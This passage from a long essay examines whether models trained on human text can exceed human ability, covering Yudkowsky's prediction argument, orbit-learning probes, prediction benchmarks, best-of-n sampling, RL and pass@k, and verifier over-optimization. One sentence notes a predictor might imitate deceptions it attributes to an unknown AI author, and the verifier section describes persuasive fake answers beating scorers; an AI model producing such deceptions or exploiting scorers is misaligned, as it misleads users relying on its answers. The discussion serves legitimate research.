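where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The *epiplexity* of the data is |P*|, the length of the best program. The second term, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, or the part of the data that looks random to this observer. A long series of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any other. A string that just alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

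Conway's Game of Life shows how epiplexity can exceed the complexity of the source. The game consists of a grid of cells that are on or off, and a short rule that determines each cell's next state from its neighbours. The patterns that emerge include "gliders", small groups of cells that travel across the grid. An observer with enough time can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying the rule a thousand times, which requires only a short program. An observer with less time has to recognise the gliders and other patterns and learn how fast they move and what happens when they collide. This requires a longer program, containing knowledge that isn't in the rule.

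Finzi and colleagues found emergence in a one-dimensional system simpler than the Game of Life, though they have not proved that the Game of Life itself meets their formal definition. When one network had to predict a later state directly, it learned more structure as they gave it more computing power, at least up to a point. Another network could work through the intermediate states, and above a certain amount of computing power it suddenly did better with a much simpler program, probably because it had learned to apply the system's rule step by step.

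This is good evidence that matching a distribution can produce new concepts, but much weaker evidence that an imitator of people could surpass them. The observer learns about gliders to make up for limited computing power, and an observer with more computing power predicts at least as well without them. The rule of the Game of Life also fits in a few lines, whereas human text comes from billions of brains and the world they describe. A model can easily contain more structure than that rule and still contain far less than humanity.

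Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the new structure may also be useless for the task at hand, but they found some encouraging signs. In their measurements, text had more epiplexity than chess games or images, which may help explain why training on text is useful for so many other tasks. They also trained networks on the same human chess games in two formats. Networks that saw the final position first and then predicted the moves leading to it learned more structure than those that saw the moves first. After further training, they were also better at judging who was ahead in a position, though no better at chess puzzles. The further training used evaluations from outside the game records, so the final networks were not pure imitators, but the difference between them came from how much they had learned from people's games. It remains open whether text contains many useful patterns that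 people have not noticed, because epiplexity counts all structure equally, including what readers already know.

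## Why predicting people can be harder than being them

People often write down things they could not have predicted. A reporter lists the results of an election the morning after the vote, but could not have given the exact numbers the day before. A language model trained on such lists gets a lower loss the better it forecasts elections, even after it has become a better forecaster than the reporter. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky builds a general argument on this difference between writing text and predicting it. Most of the earlier replies to the ceiling argument needed several authors who make different mistakes or know different things, but this one works even with a single author.

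### Text that is easier to write than to predict

Yudkowsky's first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. To write the line "2021, 43, 47", a person picks 43 and 47, multiplies them and puts the product first. A predictor gets 2021 first and has to factor it. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method can recover them from the product in a reasonable time. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and a good one is also easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If a web page prints each hash before the text it came from, predicting that text means reversing the function.

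Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers. The examples only show that predicting a text can take far more ability than writing it, which is also true of more ordinary text. A scientist writes the results section after running the experiment, while the predictor has only the earlier sections. An author may revise a paragraph for days, while the network has to predict each token in one pass through its layers. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting a particular person's mistakes takes detailed knowledge of that person.

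Yudkowsky's argument has two steps. First, the loss falls whenever the network gives more probability to the text that came next. Second, a system more capable than the author can predict some text better than a system that is only as capable. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after the network has matched the author. This is consistent with the theorem behind the ceiling argument, because the theorem limits the score of plain samples, while Yudkowsky's argument is about the ability that good prediction requires. A network could have that ability without showing it in its output.

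*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a historical example. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the nightly positions of the planets. He never found the laws behind them, but Johannes Kepler later used the records to discover that planets move in ellipses. An AI trained only on texts written up to 1601 would have to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky, and a network that can predict when this will happen gets a lower loss. Training would therefore strengthen any part of the network that captures how planets move, which Brahe did not know and did not need to know, since he could look up and record what he saw.

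### What the loss rewards and what training reaches

Yudkowsky's post ends with the stronger claim that a GPT model's task is harder than "being an actual human". One commenter agrees in a long reply that text prediction has no ceiling at the human level, but calls this comparison a "type error". Much of what the brain does is predict sensory signals, and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting all text perfectly. The comparison therefore depends on how well each task must be done. People predict what they see well enough to live a normal life, which GPT-4 can't do, but GPT-4 predicts text better than people can, so neither task is simply harder.

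Yudkowsky answered with the narrower claim that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". He said the post was aimed at readers who think that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than its writers. The critic agreed that those readers are wrong. The objection doesn't refute the narrower claim, which is enough to answer the ceiling argument.

The critic's other, more serious objection is that a large reward for solving an extremely hard task may not make anyone able to solve it. The critic offers readers a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, but the offer makes nobody smarter. Similarly, knowing the lowest possible loss on internet text doesn't help much in predicting the loss a real network will reach.

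Unlike this offer, training proceeds by small steps, each of which has to lower the loss a little. Brahe's journal allows such steps, because even a rough guess at the position of Mars improves the predictions and a closer guess improves them further. But a good hash function allows hardly any, because partial progress towards reversing it barely helps predict the text. The factors of a large number are likewise effectively random to a network with limited computing power, as in the earlier discussion of epiplexity. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most convincing for text where a little more understanding always brings slightly better predictions.

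A real network also has limited capacity, and training tends to use that capacity where it lowers the loss most. The critic doubts that a network would devote much of it to people's random mistakes, which are hard to predict, like lottery numbers. Systematic mistakes are more predictable, but the simplest way to predict them may be to copy the process that causes them. A network that did this would become more like the people it predicts, but not necessarily smarter.

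### Predicting orbits without learning the laws of motion

Vafa, Chang and colleagues tried something close to the Brahe example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated solar systems, using 10 million sequences and 20 billion tokens. They turned the planets' positions into tokens using a grid with 7,000 steps in each direction, and had the network predict the next position. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

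To find out what the network had learned, the researchers gave it a little further training on a related task. Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to predict these forces. The researchers gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions of the rest were poor.

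They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search did find the correct law in the answers of a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

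A similar test with the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict well while understanding little. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on game records until most of the moves they predicted were legal, then trained them further to output the whole board. The boards they produced often contained errors, but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had recovered little more of the board than they needed to predict the next move.

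Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on the way the planets' positions were encoded. Because each of the 7,000 steps was a separate token, nothing told the network that neighbouring steps are close together in space. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that the network would learn to cope with its own small errors. They then looked for physical quantities in the network's internal activity, measuring how well they could recover each one on a scale where 1 is perfect:

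| Positions the network could use | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| The last 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| The last 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Given a long history of positions, the network fitted an ellipse to them, as Kepler did. It precisely represented Newton's forces only when the researchers cut the history to two positions. But it predicted better with the long history, especially far into the future, so Kepler's description gave a lower loss than Newton's.

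These results partly support the Brahe example, since a network that only learned to predict positions found the ellipses that Brahe missed. Its task was easier than working from Brahe's records, because its positions came from a simulation with the sun fixed at the centre, while Brahe observed from a moving Earth. It also learned by minimising squared error on numbers, so it was not a language model. Even the version that represented forces could not write down a law, and Liu and colleagues found those forces only because they already knew what to look for.

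Training on prediction can therefore give a network an ability that its source lacks, but the ability may be narrow. A superintelligent oracle would need understanding that carries over to new problems, which the networks in Vafa and colleagues' experiments did not acquire.

### How well people and models predict text

Small language models overtook people at predicting ordinary text years ago. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people read random passages from web pages and guess each next token, showing them the correct token after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the average participant was right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people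 who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

Tokens are an unnatural unit for people, and the gap became much smaller when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. A language model's loss also depends on the probabilities it assigns, not just on which token it ranks first. So in a second experiment, 54 people saw a passage with two possible next tokens, one from the real text and one from a small version of GPT-2, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. From 1,640 answers, the researchers estimated that people would also have a higher loss than this small model. That estimate is rough, because some participants found the scoring hard to understand and people are often bad at stating probabilities.

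*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models' advantage may come from their wider general knowledge, and that a model can predict well and still plan badly. GPT-2, for example, predicted text better than people but wrote much less coherently, so superhuman prediction of the average token does not guarantee superhuman writing. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer has to find only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones.

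A more demanding test is to predict scientific results. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023 and wrote a second version of each, changing the main result but not the background or methods. For example, they turned a decrease into an increase or swapped the roles of two brain regions. Human experts and language models then had to pick the real abstract from each pair. Luo and colleagues measured how unexpected each version was to a model (its perplexity) and counted the less unexpected one as the model's choice.

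On 200 pairs, 15 models were right 81.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 per cent for the 171 experts. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The human score rose to 66.2 per cent when counting only answers from people who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on that item. Every model beat the experts, including some with only 7 billion parameters. Base models, which are the closest to a pure imitation oracle, did slightly worse after further training for conversation.

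The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that had changed, so they must have used the background and methods as well. This is evidence against the worry that they only detected the editing and knew nothing about the brain. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and a small model that they trained only on earlier neuroscience papers beat the experts too. The test is still much easier than predicting a result without being given options, because one of the two options is always right.

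These numbers support the central step of Yudkowsky's argument. A predictor that matches the experts' 63.4 per cent accuracy on such pairs, and always states that probability, has an expected loss of 0.66 on the choice. At the models' 81.4 per cent, the expected loss is 0.48. Training that lowers the loss therefore favours predicting better than the experts do.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

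Training only on old text allows a stricter test, because the model can't have read about later events if the filtering works. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) lists several models besides talkie that were trained only on historical text, including Ranke-4B and TimeCapsuleLLM. Finance researchers also train series of models with yearly cutoffs, so that knowledge of later events can't leak into tests of the models' forecasts.

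Levine and colleagues used talkie, a language model whose training text ends in 1930, to measure how unexpected short *New York Times* descriptions of historical events were. The measure rose for events after the cutoff, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, according to a passage in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*. *A Language Model from 1913* found a similar pattern with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Each historical model's loss began to rise around its own cutoff and stayed higher.

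This shows that the models' knowledge ends about where it should, but not that they are bad forecasters. Even the best possible predictor in 1930 would have found the 1960s surprising. It would be more useful to compare the models' forecasts with those that well-informed people made at the time. *A Language Model from 1913* also tests the models with direct questions about historical events, and counts correct answers about events after their cutoff as a sign of leaked data. That is sensible with models of this size, but it means that any real foresight would be counted as leakage too.

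Other projects aim to make scientific discoveries. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a model with 3.29 billion parameters that was trained on text written before 1900, with extra training on physics. This is an intermediate version, and later stages of the project include "discovery RL" (reinforcement learning). If the finished model rediscovers some twentieth-century physics, the rewards used in that training may be the reason, so the intermediate version would be the better test of what imitation can do.

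### Why the skill may not appear in the answer

Even if an oracle becomes much better than people at predicting what they write, it may still give ordinary answers to users' questions. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes that person will make. She makes the same mistakes when she plays the part, although she may be far less error-prone herself. The audience learns how well she imitates the person, but not what she would have said in her own words.

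A predictor can therefore become more accurate without giving better answers. In the chess experiment with players short of time, the network that predicted people more accurately also blundered more often, because the players did. Taking the most likely answer removes random mistakes but leaves the mistakes people share, which an excellent predictor predicts accurately.

The neuroscience test suggests one way to get at the hidden skill. Suppose a user gives an ideal predictor the methods of a new experiment, followed by "Asked to guess the outcome, the neuroscientist said". The predictor's continuation should be right about 63 per cent of the time, as the experts were. To predict what happened rather than what a neuroscientist would guess, the user can instead write two versions of the finished abstract and compare the probabilities the predictor gives them. A predictor as good as the models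 in the test will favour the right version 81 per cent of the time.

This works because a results section is mainly a record of the world. Much of the advice people would want from a superintelligence has no such record. The many essays on how to prevent wars, for instance, mostly contain their authors' opinions, so predicting them well means predicting those opinions. The user can instead ask for a record, such as what a historian will report after a certain treaty, but the predictor then has to forecast the historian's judgement as well as the events.

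A network may have learned patterns in the news that no person could put into words, and these help most if it predicts a story's outcome directly, without imitating anyone's reasoning. But it may also have learned many of its most useful methods by copying the steps that people write down, so asking for the outcome directly isn't always best. Prompting it to write a careful analysis first gives it more computation and lets it use those methods, though it may also imitate an analyst's mistakes.

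Weak prediction can also make the output worse than the original text. A person can write a hash followed by its source text by choosing the text first and then computing the hash. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that a network could in principle do the same, by internally choosing a phrase and writing its hash before the phrase. The pair would be valid, but the phrase would almost never be the one in the training text, so this method would not lower the loss. The network gets a lower loss by spreading its probability evenly over the possible characters, which produces a meaningless hash followed by unrelated text.

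### Asking for a better author

The obvious remedy is to ask the network how someone better than the typical author would answer. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a 2023 podcast interview, Patel put the ceiling argument to Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. Sutskever suggested asking the network, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" No such person has to exist. When Patel asked where the network would get the insight, Sutskever said it would come from ordinary people's data. To predict them well, the network has to learn how their thoughts lead to what they write, and it could then work out what someone with a new combination of traits would do. Sutskever thought this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

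The proposal seems most plausible when the imagined person differs from real ones in familiar ways. Human text includes work by careful and careless people, and by people who know a lot and people who know little. A network could learn how each trait affects what people write, and then predict what a doctor who has read everything and never gets tired would write. It is less clear what the network should predict for a person who has an idea that nobody has had. The training loss doesn't determine the answer, because no training text shows what such a person would write.

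One commenter on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* proposes training a model on scientific papers up to 2010, each with its title and date, and then prompting it with titles and dates from 2020. Another objects that a paper on a newly discovered species of bacteria contains facts that can't be deduced from earlier papers. The reply is that a clever enough predictor could still piece together some of the later findings. The objector accepts this but doubts that the model would write a real 2020 paper rather than "a piece of fiction that could have been written in 2010".

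That doubt applies to any prompt that describes an exceptional author. Ordinary novelists write the lines of fictional geniuses, so after the words "the greatest mathematician in history explained the proof", the most likely continuation in human text may well be a vague speech with no proof. The network has to infer from the prompt who is really writing, and a claim of genius is weak evidence that the writer is one.

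Suppose that one in 10,000 texts that announce a proof of a famous open problem contains a real proof. An ideal predictor would then write a real proof at most once in 10,000 tries, even if it could write one every time. The user can improve the odds by adding details to the prompt that usually go with real proofs, such as the format of a leading journal. If these details are a thousand times as common in texts with real proofs as in the others, the odds rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11. But hoaxers and novelists can copy a journal's format too, and the details help only if the network can find the proof.

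Chess shows that ability can be the limiting factor. A user can ask the chess network Allie for a strong player by entering a high rating, but without searching ahead, Allie still fell well short of the grandmaster-level players it was imitating. Asking for a rating of 3500, far above any human's, would add another problem, because no person has ever played a game at that level. A cleaner test of Sutskever's idea would be to train a network on games by players rated up to 1500, labeled with their ratings, and then ask it to play like someone rated 2000.

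Users can also ask for a good result. In reinforcement learning, a return-conditioned policy is a network that learns to imitate recorded behaviour labelled with the total reward that followed, so a user can later request behaviour that goes with a high reward. Human text sometimes has the same structure. Many chess records, for example, give the result before the moves, so a user can begin a record with a win for White and let the network choose White's moves.

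Suppose that players in some position choose a strong move 20 per cent of the time and win 80 per cent of those games. Otherwise they choose a weak move and win 40 per cent of the time. Among the games they win, the strong move appears with probability

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 1/3

A network that imitates the winners therefore plays the strong move a third of the time instead of a fifth. If the rest of the game goes as before, its chance of winning rises from 48 to 53 per cent. This improvement over the typical player requires no outside scorer, but the network still plays the weak move more often, because most winners played it and won in spite of it.

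Asking for very good results can also select for luck. If everyone in the data who made a million dollars in a week did it by winning the lottery, a faithful continuation of "How I made a million dollars this week" will be advice to buy a ticket. Asking for a skilled author avoids this, but it requires a reliable sign of skill in the text, such as a chess rating, and most fields have nothing as precise.

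Asking for more impressive text creates another problem, because a person is less likely to have written it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) warns that a predictor may infer that the author of such a text is an AI. That inference would be reasonable for a network trained on recent text, given the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026. The user would then get a prediction of what some unknown AI would write, including any errors or deceptions the network predicts from it.

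## Drawing many answers and keeping the best

Suppose an oracle writes a correct proof of a famous open problem once in 10,000 tries. A user can have it write 30,000 drafts with the same prompt, which gives a 95 per cent chance that at least one contains a correct proof, and use a proof-checking program to find it. This method is called best-of-n sampling. The proof checker is an example of a verifier, a procedure that scores or checks answers. The last premise of the ceiling argument is that nothing outside the model chooses among its outputs, so the argument doesn't apply to this method.

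### What a perfect verifier adds

If each draw is right with probability p and the verifier never makes a mistake, the chance of getting a right answer from n independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When the three authors are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, a single sample is right half the time. The better of two samples is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the best author, and the best of ten is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

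This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the best author could also use the verifier and would succeed within two tries 84 per cent of the time. But few people would make a thousand serious attempts at one question. The oracle also draws on every author, so best-of-n resembles asking n randomly chosen people and keeping the best reply. One of them may know something that the best author overall would never think of.

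Selection also works when a majority vote would fail. If one scientist in a thousand has the right theory and the rest share a wrong one, a thousand draws at temperature 1 include the right theory 63 per cent of the time, and three thousand include it 95 per cent of the time. Sharpening to a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance for a thousand draws to 0.1 per cent. A user with a good verifier therefore wants varied answers, even if most of them are bad.

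Many answers vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, and for these the benefit of drawing more answers falls off quickly. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 draws averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, these are scores of 149 and 173. Going from a thousand draws to a million adds only about half as much as the first thousand did.

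Selection also moves the answers away from what the network normally writes, and researchers measure this with the KL divergence between the two distributions. Many papers had stated that it equals

ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, where the same draw rarely comes up twice. It gives 5.9 for a thousand draws and 12.8 for a million, so even a million draws leave the answers fairly close to the network's own distribution.

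### Checking one step at a time

Repeated drawing breaks down when an answer needs many unlikely choices in a row. Suppose a solution takes 20 unusual steps and the network gets each one right with probability 0.1. A whole draft is then right with probability 0.1^20, and the user needs about 10^20 drafts. If the verifier can check each step, the network can redraw the first step until it passes, which takes ten draws on average, and then go on to the second. The whole solution takes about 200 draws. Checks at longer intervals fall in between:

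| The verifier checks | Average number of draws |
|---|---|
| only the finished solution | 10^20 |
| every ten steps | 20 billion |
| every five steps | 400,000 |
| every two steps | 1,000 |
| every step | 200 |

Each draw here is one attempt at the text between two checks. The saving in draws is much smaller on ordinary text but still useful. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing the best continuation block by block generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with about a tenth as many draws.

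The verifier has to recognise a good step, which is difficult. A proof checker can confirm that a step follows from the earlier ones, but most valid steps don't help prove the theorem, and a mathematician who has taken 19 of them may be no closer to a proof. Programming is easier in this respect because an unfinished program may already pass some of the tests.

### What base models can already solve

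Researchers measure the potential of repeated drawing with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. Brown and colleagues used it to study repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). Yue, Chen and colleagues used it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Their mathematics experiments started from base models in the Qwen and Llama families.

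The RL-trained models did better with only a few tries, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 tries than its RL-trained version did. On a set of competition problems, one model's pass@256 before RL was more than 40 points higher than its pass@1 afterwards, whichever of six RL methods the researchers used. Using a perfect verifier to choose from 256 of the original model's answers would therefore have solved many more of these problems than taking a single answer from the RL-trained model.

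A high pass@k doesn't always mean a user can find the right answer, though. The researchers had the answer key, but someone with a new problem needs another way to tell which of the 256 answers is right.

A high k also makes it easier to score well by guessing. Random guessing among the thousand possible AIME answers would give a pass@1,024 of 64 per cent. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and for five of six clear cases from AIME. The same pattern appeared in programming, where code is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

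*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. With 64 samples per problem, the original model solved all 29. These were easy problems, though, and the paper also reports a modest gain in reasoning after much longer RL training.

These results show that a network can often write correct answers that do not appear in its usual output. They do not directly show what imitation alone can do, because the Qwen models are not pure oracles.

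### Whether rewards teach anything new

If RL only makes rare successes common, the network already had the RL-trained model's abilities before RL, and drawing enough answers and checking them with a verifier could have brought them out. But if RL can teach a network to solve problems it had practically no chance of solving, there are some abilities that best-of-n can't produce.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the first view. In its model, a network has a fixed set of strategies, and RL shifts probability towards those that succeed most often. Suppose strategy A always solves 60 per cent of the problems, strategy B always solves the other 40 per cent, and each always fails on the other's problems. A network that uses them equally often has a pass@1 of 50 per cent and a pass@10 of 99.9 per cent. If RL makes it use A 90 per cent of the time, pass@1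 rises to 58 per cent but pass@10 falls to 86 per cent, because only one attempt in ten, on average, now uses B.

Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder for the network. The result can fail if one strategy is nearly as good on every problem as the strategies specialized for it. It also can't show whether RL creates new strategies, because Liu assumes a fixed set of strategies.

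Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the fall in pass@k hides real gains. In RL training, the network often gets only eight attempts at each problem per round. If even one attempt succeeds, the network would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 tries, so further training on it can't raise pass@256 but does make the network's answers less varied. Some problems that a Qwen base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during ordinary RL, but a larger number of other problems went from solvable to unsolvable.

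They then trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight tries, so the training could only make the failed attempts less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. A more refined method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, or three more problems out of 30, but gained at most 0.4 points on three larger benchmarks. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that RL extended what the model could do.

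Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give a stronger case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots, and invented a new notation and new puzzles so that no model could have read the solutions. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters tried each of the 100 test puzzles in one family 128 times. It failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average chance of success was probably below 0.03 per cent.

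RL that rewarded only perfect programs made no progress, because every attempt earned zero. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the model began to improve, but it soon levelled off with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. The researchers then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 training steps the success rate stayed below 1 per cent, and then it climbed suddenly to nearly 100. Like checking each step in the earlier example, the partial credit rewarded progress long before a complete solution appeared.

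Several other results suggest that the outcome depends on the problems and on what the network already knows:

- *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that RL could teach a model to combine skills if it had already learned each skill separately. Otherwise, the model without RL caught up within 32 tries.
- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 when a teacher gave guidance on problems at or beyond the model's limit. Here some of the new ability may have come from the teacher.
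- *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was correct too. By that standard, an RL-trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

In *Ring-Zero*, the largest experiment so far, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. The model's pass@1,024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept improving. They conclude that RL first finds solutions the base model almost never wrote and then makes them reliable, but can't supply mathematical ideas missing from the original training.

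Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the disagreement in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with the most common digit appearing about 16 times as often as the rarest, and then continued with RL. RL on the common digits reduced the number of digits the network could get right in several tries. RL on the rare ones increased that number at first, but then the network began to forget the common digits and the number fell. They found a similar trade-off in language models. Forgetting can cancel out the gains on hard problems in familiar subjects such as mathematics, but the models have little to forget on unfamiliar puzzles.

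Ordinary RL on familiar problems therefore seems mostly to make existing abilities reliable. Drawing enough answers from a base model and picking among them with a verifier can do much the same. But solving Sun and colleagues' puzzles by drawing alone would have taken an extremely large number of draws.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

The rarer the right answer, the more accurate the verifier has to be. Suppose one answer in a thousand is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also a small share of the wrong ones. Most of the answers it sees are wrong, so even a low error rate lets many through:

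| Share of wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

Drawing more answers doesn't change these percentages, because it adds right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

With a verifier that gives scores, more draws can actually do harm. Suppose one answer in 100 is right and scores 9 out of 10, while one in 10,000 is a persuasive fake that scores 10. All the others score less than 9. The chance that the top-scoring answer is right first rises and then collapses:

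| Number of draws | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | less than 0.01% |

Researchers call this over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using reward models, which are networks trained to predict how good an answer is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, later worked out the theory. They bound the loss in quality, compared with a much better way of answering, by a sum of two terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

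C/n + √(n × ε²)

where ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the network's ordinary answers, and C measures how rarely the network writes the good ones. If good answers make up one in a thousand, C is about 1,000. The first term shrinks as more draws make a good answer more likely to appear. The second grows because more draws also turn up more of the strange answers that the scorer overrates. The best n lies somewhere in between, and the user usually doesn't know where.

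The same thing happened in their experiments with GSM8K problems and a publicly available reward model. As n grew, the chosen answers kept getting higher scores, but after a certain point fewer of them were correct.

Huang and colleagues also propose a remedy, which estimates from the samples how high a score needs to be and then draws at random from the answers above that threshold, favouring higher scores. With a suitable setting, drawing more answers never pushes its performance below a guaranteed level. Quantilizers, a proposal from AI safety research, similarly pick at random from the top share of the options instead of taking the best one. But no method can fully make up for a bad scorer. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss is at least a quarter of √(C × ε²), however many answers the user draws. If good answers become a hundred times rarer, this minimum becomes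 ten times as large.

### Answers that nobody can recognise

A proof checker such as Lean comes close to the perfect verifier. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, whether or not a person could have found or understood the proof. The main remaining risk is that someone has mistranslated the theorem into the checker's language, so that the proof is valid but proves something else. Software tests are weaker, because a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested case.

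For most of the advice people might want from a superintelligence, the only verifier is a human judge. People can often recognise a better answer than they could produce. An editor who picks the best of a thousand essays will probably get one they couldn't have written. But this works only as long as the editor can tell good essays from slightly better ones. When they can't, they will pick the essay that impresses them most, which may not be the best.

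A superhuman answer may also look wrong. Suppose one economic plan in a thousand is far better than anything people have thought of, but the judge finds only a tenth of such plans convincing, along with a hundredth of the others. About 1 per cent of the plans the judge approves are then superhuman. That is ten times the original share, but the user still can't tell which ones they are. The user can check some answers, such as weather forecasts, by waiting to see what happens, but an economic plan may take decades to show results, and a country can try only one at a time.

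Using a more capable judge may not help either. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) had the language model Llama 2 summarize news articles, then trained new copies of it on a selection of the summaries. Selection by Llama 3 worked about as well as random selection, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2. Selection by Llama 2 itself worked better.

An oracle could also judge its own answers and stay pure. Talwar and colleagues ranked answers by the network's own probability, which is a form of sharpening. Feng and colleagues trained a transformer to calculate eigenvalues, which are characteristic numbers of a matrix. Its single most likely answer was accurate to within 1 per cent for 20.2 per cent of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4 per cent of them, but the candidate it ranked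 first was that accurate for only 19.2 per cent.

A user could instead ask the oracle to predict what an expert referee would write about each answer. This might catch many ordinary mistakes, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. But an accurate prediction of the review would also miss any errors the referee would miss.

### Whose ability it is

When an oracle and a proof checker together produce a proof that no mathematician could find, it isn't obvious which one to credit. The oracle wrote every line, and if a program that types random letters replaced it, finding a proof would take practically forever. But the oracle also wrote thousands of failed proofs and couldn't distinguish them from the correct one, so the checker was needed to identify it.

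Information theory gives a rough way to compare how much the network and the checker each contribute. Picking out an event of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits of information, so if the network writes a proof once in a thousand tries, the checker supplies about 10 bits by picking it out. Producing a particular page of 2,000 characters by random typing takes about 9,500 bits, so by this measure the network supplies nearly all the information. If the network needed 10^20 drafts, the checker would supply 66 bits, which is still a small part of the total, but that is far more drafts than anyone could generate.

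But this measure treats all bits alike, and the ten bits from the checker may be exactly the ones that human mathematicians lacked. It seems fairest to say that imitation can enable a network to propose a superhuman answer, but that giving one reliably takes both the network and the checker, since the network alone will produce a failed proof 999 times out of 1,000.

### Training on the selected answers

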